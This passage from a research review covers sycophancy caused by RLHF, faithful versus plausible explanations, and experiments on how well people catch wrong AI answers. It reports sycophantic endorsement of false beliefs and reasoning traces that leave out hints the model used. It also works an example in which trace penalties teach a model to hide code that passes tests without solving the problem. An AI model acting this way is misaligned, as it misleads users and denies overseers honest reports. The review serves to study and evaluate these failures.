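Using language models as raters doesn't avoid the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models preferred the more sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. Further training on examples in which the worse response had the unwanted feature cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of that drop was in disagreement about vagueness and jargon, while disagreement about lists and sycophancy rose slightly.

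### Sycophancy: plausibility fitted to one user

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Most cues, such as length or citations, can make an answer seem right to many readers, whereas the effect of agreement depends on what the person who asked believes. If someone already thinks that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, an answer that agrees will seem plausible to them.

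If raters reward agreement, RLHF can increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and measure how often the model endorses it. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user gets one score from the reward model and every answer that corrects the user gets another. Then

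odds of agreeing after training = odds before × *e*^(*β* × gap),

where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose the gap is 0.5. The table shows how often two models would endorse the false belief.

| | Before training | Light training (*β* = 1) | Heavy training (*β* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure of the facts | 30% | 41% | 76% |
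| Model confident of the facts | 1% | 1.6% | 7% |

The same preference for agreement increases sycophancy far more when the model was already likely to agree. If raters reward corrections more than agreement, the gap is negative and the same formula predicts that sycophancy will fall.

In practice, scores vary within each group of answers, so the average can be misleading. Suppose 70% of a model's answers correct the user, 27% agree clumsily and 3% agree charmingly. The reward model scores the charming answers highest, the corrections second and the clumsy answers last. The corrections could easily have a higher average score than the answers that agree, even though the highest-scoring answers agree with the user.

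Suppose the system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. The user sees an agreeing answer 30% of the time if the system writes one answer, but only about 12% of the time if it writes four. With 64 answers, at least one is likely to be charming, and the user sees an agreeing answer 86% of the time. A developer who tested the method with only four answers would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

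These results show what follows if the reward favours agreement, but not how often it does. Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

#### Does sycophancy start earlier?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF and similar methods are not the main cause. They tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After pretraining, the models go through instruction tuning, in which they imitate example responses to requests, and then preference training, which uses human or automated comparisons.

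The researchers used three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures habits such as validating the user's feelings and accepting their assumptions when they ask for advice. The table gives the range of scores across the three models.

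| | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% |
| Perez | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| ELEPHANT | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the Perez test, came instead in OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check. Rewarding correctness on some tasks evidently doesn't prevent a model from deferring to users on others.

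The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in instruction tuning as in preference training. Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic the examples were using a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. They found that examples from the two stages were about equally sycophantic on average, and that the most sycophantic collections all came from instruction tuning.

The study is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples used for instruction tuning, so they may have passed on some of the sycophancy. In all three model families, the responses that raters had chosen also showed more of the sycophancy pattern than those they had rejected. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training can amplify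 this kind of bias.

The two papers are compatible because the theory predicts an increase only when the reward favours agreement, and a large increase only when training optimises strongly for that reward. All three of these models learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and none has more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

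#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed.

OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

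Most of the measures OpenAI relied on were thus versions of the human reward, and they were misleading. But the update combined several changes, so the case can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

It also involved a different kind of feedback from most RLHF. Chandna and colleagues note that paid annotators and users are not interchangeable. An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question and follows the company's instructions, which may include checking facts. A user who clicks thumbs-up is often rating a response to their own idea, so they have more reason to be pleased when the response agrees with them.

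## Explanations that convince and explanations that are faithful

When an AI system explains an answer, it usually makes a claim about the world, such as why a mushroom is poisonous. The explanation often also implies that the system used this reasoning to reach its answer. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose a program identifies death caps, a deadly mushroom, in photographs. Many of its training photographs came from a field guide that put a red border around poisonous species, so the program may have learned to look for the border instead of the mushroom. The table shows four explanations it could give for a correct answer.

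| | Matches what the program used | Doesn't match what the program used |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reason** | "It has white gills and a cup at the base" (the program used the gills and the cup) | "It has white gills and a cup at the base" (the program used the border) |
| **Bad reason** | "The picture has a red border" (the program used the border) | "The cap is shiny" (the program used the border) |

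The two explanations in the top row are identical. A mushroom expert would approve of both, but a program that relies on the border will fail in a forest.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn researchers not to treat evidence that an explanation is plausible as evidence that it is faithful to the model's process. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation.

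Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation cites previous convictions but the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge would see no reason to object. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

### Scoring explanations by overlap

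Many explanation methods produce a heat map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the model, such as words in a review or areas of a scan. To score a heat map for plausibility, researchers often ask a person to mark the parts that matter and then measure how far the two selections overlap. One common measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = number of parts that both selected ÷ number of parts that either selected.

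Suppose a radiologist divides a brain scan into small squares and marks 100 of them as tumour. Three heat maps of the same scan might score as follows.

| Heat map | Squares highlighted | Highlighted squares inside the tumour | IoU | Share of highlights inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 120 | 60 | 60 ÷ 160 = 0.375 | 50% |
| Narrow | 20 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 | 100% |
| Corner label | 20 | 0 | 0 ÷ 120 = 0 | 0% |

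For the broad map, the number that either selected is 100 + 120 − 60 = 160. This map has the highest IoU, but the narrow map has the largest share of its highlights inside the tumour, a measure Jin and colleagues used in an experiment. The third map scores lowest on both measures because it highlights a label printed in the corner of the scan. But if the model relied on that label, perhaps because it identifies a hospital that treats most of the severe cases, only the third map is faithful.

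Scores like these have been common in research. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining AI models, 181 of which included a quantitative test. By Jin and colleagues' count, 62 of the 181 used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

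Another third of the 312 papers offered only examples, which readers can judge mainly by whether they look reasonable. Together, these groups make up slightly more than half of the papers. The review only covers papers up to 2020, but *Unifying VXAI* still lists plausibility as a goal in 2025, partly because plausibility makes people more willing to accept explanations.

### The case against plausibility scores

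Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. An explanation should describe what happened inside the model, and a radiologist reaches a diagnosis by a different process. The radiologist's marks are therefore evidence about tumours rather than about the model, even when they match the model's explanation.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that faithful explanations can get unfairly low scores for plausibility, because models sometimes rely on things that people would ignore, such as the texture of an object or accidental patterns in the training data.

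A low score is also hard to interpret. As Nauta and colleagues note, a strange explanation may mean that the model reasoned badly or that the explanation method failed, and people can't tell which by looking at it. High scores can mislead too. Some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture. A person who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the model recognized the bird, although the outline would look much the same whatever the model had learned.

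Some evidence does link plausibility to accuracy. If a model has learned sensible features, a faithful explanation will show them, and the model's answers should be right more often. *VisFIS* (2022) studied models that answer questions about images and found that more plausible explanations went with more accurate answers when the explanations were highly faithful. The relationship was weak or absent for unfaithful explanations. Plausibility may therefore be a useful sign of accuracy, but only after researchers have separately tested whether the explanations are faithful.

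Jin and colleagues accept that developers may want a model to learn plausible features, but they object to choosing an explanation method because it displays such features. The developer of the mushroom program could retrain it on photographs without borders, so that it learned to use the gills, and a faithful heat map would then highlight the gills. Or the developer could leave the program unchanged and switch to an explanation method that tends to highlight the centre of every picture. Both changes would raise the overlap score, but the second would hide the fault without fixing it.

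#### Understanding without familiar features

People might also favour plausible explanations because they are easy to understand. Jin and colleagues agree that familiar features are enough for understanding if they are clear, but argue that people can understand an explanation without them.

They use the example of software that tells bees from flies. The viewer learns little if its heat map highlights an ambiguous patch of the picture, but can easily follow one that highlights the features they would have used themselves. An unexpected highlight can also make sense if a line of text describes what is there. Someone who normally looks for stripes might learn from the text that the antennae differ too. The overlap score would be equally low with or without the text, because it counts only the highlighted area.

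The example also shows that overlap is only a rough measure of plausibility. A viewer may well find the explanation with the text convincing despite its low score.

#### More plausible explanations of wrong answers

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the answer it supports is wrong. They compared 16 explanation methods on software that grades brain tumours and found that methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger share of misleading explanations.

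This evidence is weaker than it may seem. All the methods explained the same models, which made the same errors. A method that makes every explanation look better will almost automatically make more of the errors look better, and more of the right answers too. To tell whether people would be better or worse off, researchers also need to consider which answers people accept and how well they do without the AI.

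### When a person and an AI do better together

Explanations are supposed to help people catch an AI's mistakes, so that a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone. Jin and colleagues prove that plausibility can't achieve this if it is unrelated to whether the AI is right.

In their model, the person sees the AI's answer and explanation, then either accepts the answer or answers alone. More plausible explanations make acceptance more likely. As before, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that the person accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone, the team's accuracy is

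*t* = *ar* + *h*[*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)].

The first term is the share of all answers that are right and that the person accepts. The square brackets contain the share that the person rejects, and multiplying that share by *h* gives the share where the person rejects the AI's answer and then answers correctly.

If acceptance is unrelated to correctness, *r* and *f* both equal the overall acceptance rate, *p*, and the formula becomes

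*t* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't be higher than the better one. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, together they can't exceed 80%. Accepting 90% of the AI's answers gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%. The best policy is to accept all of the AI's answers, in which case the person contributes nothing.

The result changes if the person accepts 95% of right answers but only 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the person accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and rejects the other 4, along with 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The person then answers those 14 questions alone and gets about 10 (70%) right, so the team gets about 86 right in total.

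Jin and colleagues also work out exactly when the team beats both of its members. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the condition is

*r* > [*h*(1 − *a*) / *a*(1 − *h*)] × *f* + (*a* − *h*) / *a*(1 − *h*).

If the person is at least as accurate as the AI, the last term drops out. The condition for a more accurate AI is easier to understand when rearranged:

*h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

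The left side is the share of answers the person corrects by replacing a wrong answer with the right one. The right side is the share the person spoils by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

The next table applies the condition to several readers, each of whom is 70% accurate alone and has an AI that is 80% accurate. It includes the readers of the plain and polished styles from the earlier example.

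| Reader | Right answers accepted (*r*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | *r* needed to beat the AI | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts regardless of correctness | 90% | 90% | 94% | 79% |
| Polished style | 95% | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| Plain style | 90% | 60% | 77% | 83% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers | 95% | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Polishing the style lowers the team's accuracy by about three percentage points, even though the reader accepts more of the right answers. The reader's judgment then makes the team only slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

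An AI that is less accurate than the person can also help, but the person has to be more selective. If the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, *r* must be more than 2.25 times *f*. Someone who accepts half of the wrong answers can't meet this condition even by accepting every right one.

#### What the proof assumes

The formula assumes that people are as accurate on the questions where they reject the AI's answer as on the others. But questions the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. If the last reader in the table were right only half the time after rejecting an answer, the team's accuracy would be 83% instead of 86%. It would stay above 80% as long as the reader got at least 29% of those questions right, so this example doesn't depend much on the assumption.

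The proof that a team can't do better matters less for people who know their own strengths. Suppose a translator gets every French sentence right but only 40% of Finnish ones, while an AI gets 80% right in each language. With equal numbers of French and Finnish sentences, the translator alone gets 70% right. If the translator does the French and leaves the Finnish to the AI, they get 90% right together, and the translator doesn't have to judge whether any of the AI's sentences are plausible.

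People can also do more than accept or reject an answer. Jin and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that a doctor might treat the AI's suggestion as one more diagnosis to consider.

#### Useful but unfaithful

The proof does not require an explanation to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers than wrong ones. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system chose its answers.

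Good user performance is therefore not evidence that explanations are faithful. A developer building such a system would also need a way to tell which answers were likely to be wrong, and could show users that information instead.

Jin and colleagues recommend using plausibility as a means rather than a goal. Researchers would measure whether explanations are more plausible for right answers than for wrong ones, instead of how plausible they are on average. Jin and colleagues also want a separate test of faithfulness before anyone presents the output as an explanation.

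### How researchers test faithfulness

One common test of an explanation is to remove the parts of the input it highlights. If the model relied on them, its answer should usually change. Researchers can also keep only the highlighted parts and check whether the answer stays the same.

A different test replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones. If a heat map looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Nauta and colleagues treat passing this test as a minimum requirement, because a map that does change may still be wrong about the original model.

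Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input work poorly for self-explanations, the text in which a language model explains its own answers. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also continue to label a film review as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion. An explanation that cited those words could be unfaithful, but the model might also have used them originally and guessed once they were gone.

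Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations reflect a model's process. A model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, without a record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Self-explanations may still be faithful in some cases, but these are reasons not to assume that they are.

### Can people rely on reasoning traces?

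A reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its final answer, is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. The model reads the trace while it produces the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. But the trace may leave out other things that affected it.

Researchers look for such omissions by giving a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but they gave other reasons for their choice. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks.

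Later models trained to reason at length did somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

These low rates don't show how often traces are faithful in general, because they come from old models and from questions that a model could answer by copying the hint. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the trace has to contain at least some of the actual reasoning.

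Training could also make traces less faithful if it penalizes what a model writes in them. Suppose that in 100 programming tasks a model takes 30 shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and mentions 20 of them in its traces. The developer then penalizes every trace that mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, so after training it might take 25 and mention only 5. Mentions would have fallen by 75% but shortcuts by only 17%, and unmentioned shortcuts would have doubled from 10 to 20.

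As in the earlier example of the software agent that learned to hide error messages, the penalty depends on what a reader can see.

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' self-explanations help predict their behaviour. If someone can predict what a model will do more accurately with its explanation than from the question alone, the explanation presumably contains some information about how the model works.

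This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They expect no explanation to capture a model's process perfectly, so a strict standard would reject them all. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on what kind of question. For example, a hint's appearance in a trace is good evidence that the model detected it. But if only a quarter of the hints a model uses appear in its traces, a hint's absence is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

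### When an explanation need not be faithful

A teacher who knows from memory that 17 × 6 is 102 may still explain it as 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6. The explanation shows the student why the answer is right, even though the teacher didn't work it out that way. A student who asks a chatbot the same question probably wants to understand the multiplication rather than how the chatbot got its answer. The explanation must still be correct, because a plausible mistake would teach the student something false.

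*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that explanations should be judged by how plausible they are in context rather than by how strictly they match the algorithm. It reports that users never said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works. It also quotes an expert who warns that a false explanation may be "more fatal" in critical medical applications.

The paper still requires explanations to be accurate. An explanation of another model's decision should correspond to that model, and an explanation of a subject should correspond to the evidence and knowledge it draws on. This distinction is sensible, but the finding about users is weak support for relaxing the standard for explaining decisions. Someone turned down for a loan may have no interest in the algorithm but still assume the stated reason is the real one.

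Another argument for plausible explanations is that the most faithful ones are often too technical for most people. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could rewrite the output of other explanation methods in plain language, with wording and detail suited to the reader. The model might leave out or invent causes, so the researchers recommend limiting what it can write and checking the result against the original output.

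#### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by their "actionability", or how well the explanations help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest that models could offer arguments for people to assess, as well as translate technical explanations. A medical system might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could also argue for different views to help a group consider more options.

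This proposal is not based on an experiment. To test it, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's decisions with and without such explanations, including their accuracy, workload and the time they take. The proposal may run into difficulties, because in the study by Palta and colleagues, showing people arguments both for and against an answer narrowed the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

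Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be both faithful and actionable. They say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too obscure to use.

The requirement seems too strict for some of their own examples. A doctor who reads that a patient's low potassium counts against a diagnosis can check the blood test and a medical textbook. If both support the argument, it doesn't matter whether the model used it to reach its conclusion.

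The requirement is much more reasonable when the explanation is about the system's own decision. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and the stated reason is low income. This is plausible, and low income may well be a good reason to refuse a loan. But if the real reason was the applicant's address, the applicant could spend a year earning more and be turned down again.

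## How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

To do better than an AI alone, a reader has to accept a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Several experiments measure both shares by showing people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Readers were usually somewhat selective, but they often accepted at least half of the wrong answers.

### Exam problems that few readers could solve

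Palod and colleagues tested 125 people on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

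Everyone saw the question and the answer. One group of 25 saw nothing else, and each of the other four groups saw one addition:

- the reasoning trace that R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which another DeepSeek model argued that the answer was right
- arguments from that model both for and against the answer

| | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) | Discrimination | Judgments that were correct |
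|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
| Both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

(The paper's own tables differ from one another by up to about 1.5 points, so the columns don't match exactly.)

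The first and last groups accepted the same share of answers, but the last group was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who looked only at acceptance rates would conclude the arguments had no effect.

In the paper, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. The abstract says that both increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness", but the figures don't support this for traces.

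In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 41.9% with a trace. These figures contradict the paper's claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. Readers who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the trace didn't make this worse.

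These differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups. The true margin is wider because each person made eight judgments. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted by readers who saw both sides is therefore only suggestive, and the rise in right answers accepted with traces is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

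Readers were also poor judges of whether a reasoning trace had helped them. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may call a trace helpful when it convinces them, whether or not the answer is right.

They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the trace. But R1 had produced the answer, and a different model wrote the explanation afterward only to support it.

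### When the wrong answer is the more plausible one

Some wrong answers are easier to believe than the right ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this situation with 308 adults in the United States. They wrote questions with two possible answers based on books of surprising facts for children, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (The answer is no.)

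The researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write an explanation for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They took links to sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links. In the table, an answer counts as accepted if the participant's final answer agreed with it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
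|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 points |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they were right about 45% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people would get wrong on their first guess, and a wrong answer from the AI confirmed that guess, so the result doesn't mean that people generally prefer wrong answers.

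Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

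In an earlier paper, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave the name "adversarial helpfulness" to explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 common-sense questions and chose a wrong answer to each that they considered only slightly worse than the right one. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and a wrong answer was "trouble". People rated how convincing the answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's argument for them.

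The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with arguments from GPT-4, but by only 0.06 with an early version of Claude and 0.10 with GPT-3.5. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never very reliable. Ratings of the same answers before the arguments ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, so the differences between raters were evidently larger than most of the effects. Ajwani and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate right answers, so their experiment shows that an argument can make a wrong answer more plausible, but not that it makes wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

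### Time and the means to check

People can judge an AI's answer better if they have evidence to compare it with, but reading the evidence takes time. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both effects in an early experiment with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia. The claims were written to be hard to judge, and half were false.

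One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. (The fifth saw arguments for and against each claim.) The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
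|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Readers of ChatGPT's explanations accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, and spent about the same time on both. When they noticed an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself.

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanations (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%). They took about 1 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. Seeing both took 2.7 minutes and did not significantly improve accuracy over the paragraphs alone.

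Which kind of help is better depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the paragraphs, explanations added 8 points to people's accuracy when ChatGPT was right and cost them 19 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, explanations come out ahead when

8*a* > 19(1 − *a*),

or when *a* is above about 70%. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the two kinds of help were close.

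Current models are right far more often. If a model were right 95% of the time and people kept the same habits, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But readers of the paragraphs would catch 54% of the model's errors, compared with 35% for readers of the explanations. Reading the paragraphs, though slower, could therefore remain worthwhile when a single error would do serious harm. This calculation assumes that people would read a better model's explanations in the same way, which the experiment can't show.

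People don't always check an AI's answer, even when they can. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

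Spending longer doesn't always help either. Si and colleagues found almost no relationship between the time people took and their accuracy. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all the time they had, but still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. Time helps when people use it to find something that bears on the answer, such as a figure that contradicts it, but reading a persuasive argument more slowly may not be enough.

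Comparing answers may also help. Sharma and colleagues tested headline justifications, some of them deliberately false, and people ranked the false ones lower only when they saw the different kinds side by side. However, headlines have no single right answer, so this is evidence about trust rather than the ability to detect errors.

### What readers already know

Readers who know a subject can check an answer against what they know instead of relying on its explanation. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants said before seeing each answer whether they knew the solution. When shown only the answer, they judged 80% of answers correctly if they had said they knew the solution, and 47% if they had said they couldn't solve the problem.

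Explanations mainly helped the second group, whose judgments were correct 59% of the time with a reasoning trace. Those who said they knew the solution were correct less often with a trace (64%) than without one, but few participants said this, so the drop may well be due to chance.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people why they trusted an AI's answers. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with the AI's answer and a short explanation for each. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, then said whether they had based the rating mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their view of AI or something else.

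| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Those who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, but their average trust in wrong answers was still above the middle of the scale. They may have been mistaken about what they knew.

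Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. The abstract reports "nearly identical trust" in the two, but that describes only the ratings people based on explanations. The researchers also told a model to make the explanations persuasive and discarded the least trustworthy ones, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible than typical errors. People rated their trust instead of accepting or rejecting each answer, so the results can't be converted into false-positive rates.

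Whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones depended on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 versus 4.76). In mathematics and logic, trust was about a point higher for right answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that people can notice a faulty argument in mathematics but may lack the facts to judge a medical claim.

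People with a university degree were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They trusted right answers more than wrong ones by 0.5 to 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for people without a degree. This gap was also wider for older participants, at 1.07 points for those aged 65 or over and 0.14 for those aged 18 to 24. The oldest group was small, and these comparisons don't separate the effects of age, education and initial trust in AI.

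The public finds it particularly difficult to judge answers to medical questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, including on validity and trustworthiness. They rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' on most measures, so they may have had some sense of which AI answers were better. But both comparisons are with doctors' answers, so they aren't enough to show that people rated the two groups of AI answers differently.

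People may defer to an AI on health even when it gives no reasons. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people in the United States to rate how sure they were that various health statements were true. Some participants then saw only a one-line verdict from a supposed AI fact-checker, which was wrong half the time. More than half moved their rating towards the verdict.

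### How far expertise protects specialists

Specialists are harder to mislead, but wrong advice can still lower their accuracy sharply. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

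| Radiologists' experience | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the AI was right, so the experienced radiologists did better mainly when it was wrong. Even then, they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The AI gave ratings rather than written answers, so fluent explanations can't have caused the effect. The study began with an unbroken run of correct suggestions, which may have made the effect stronger than in ordinary practice.

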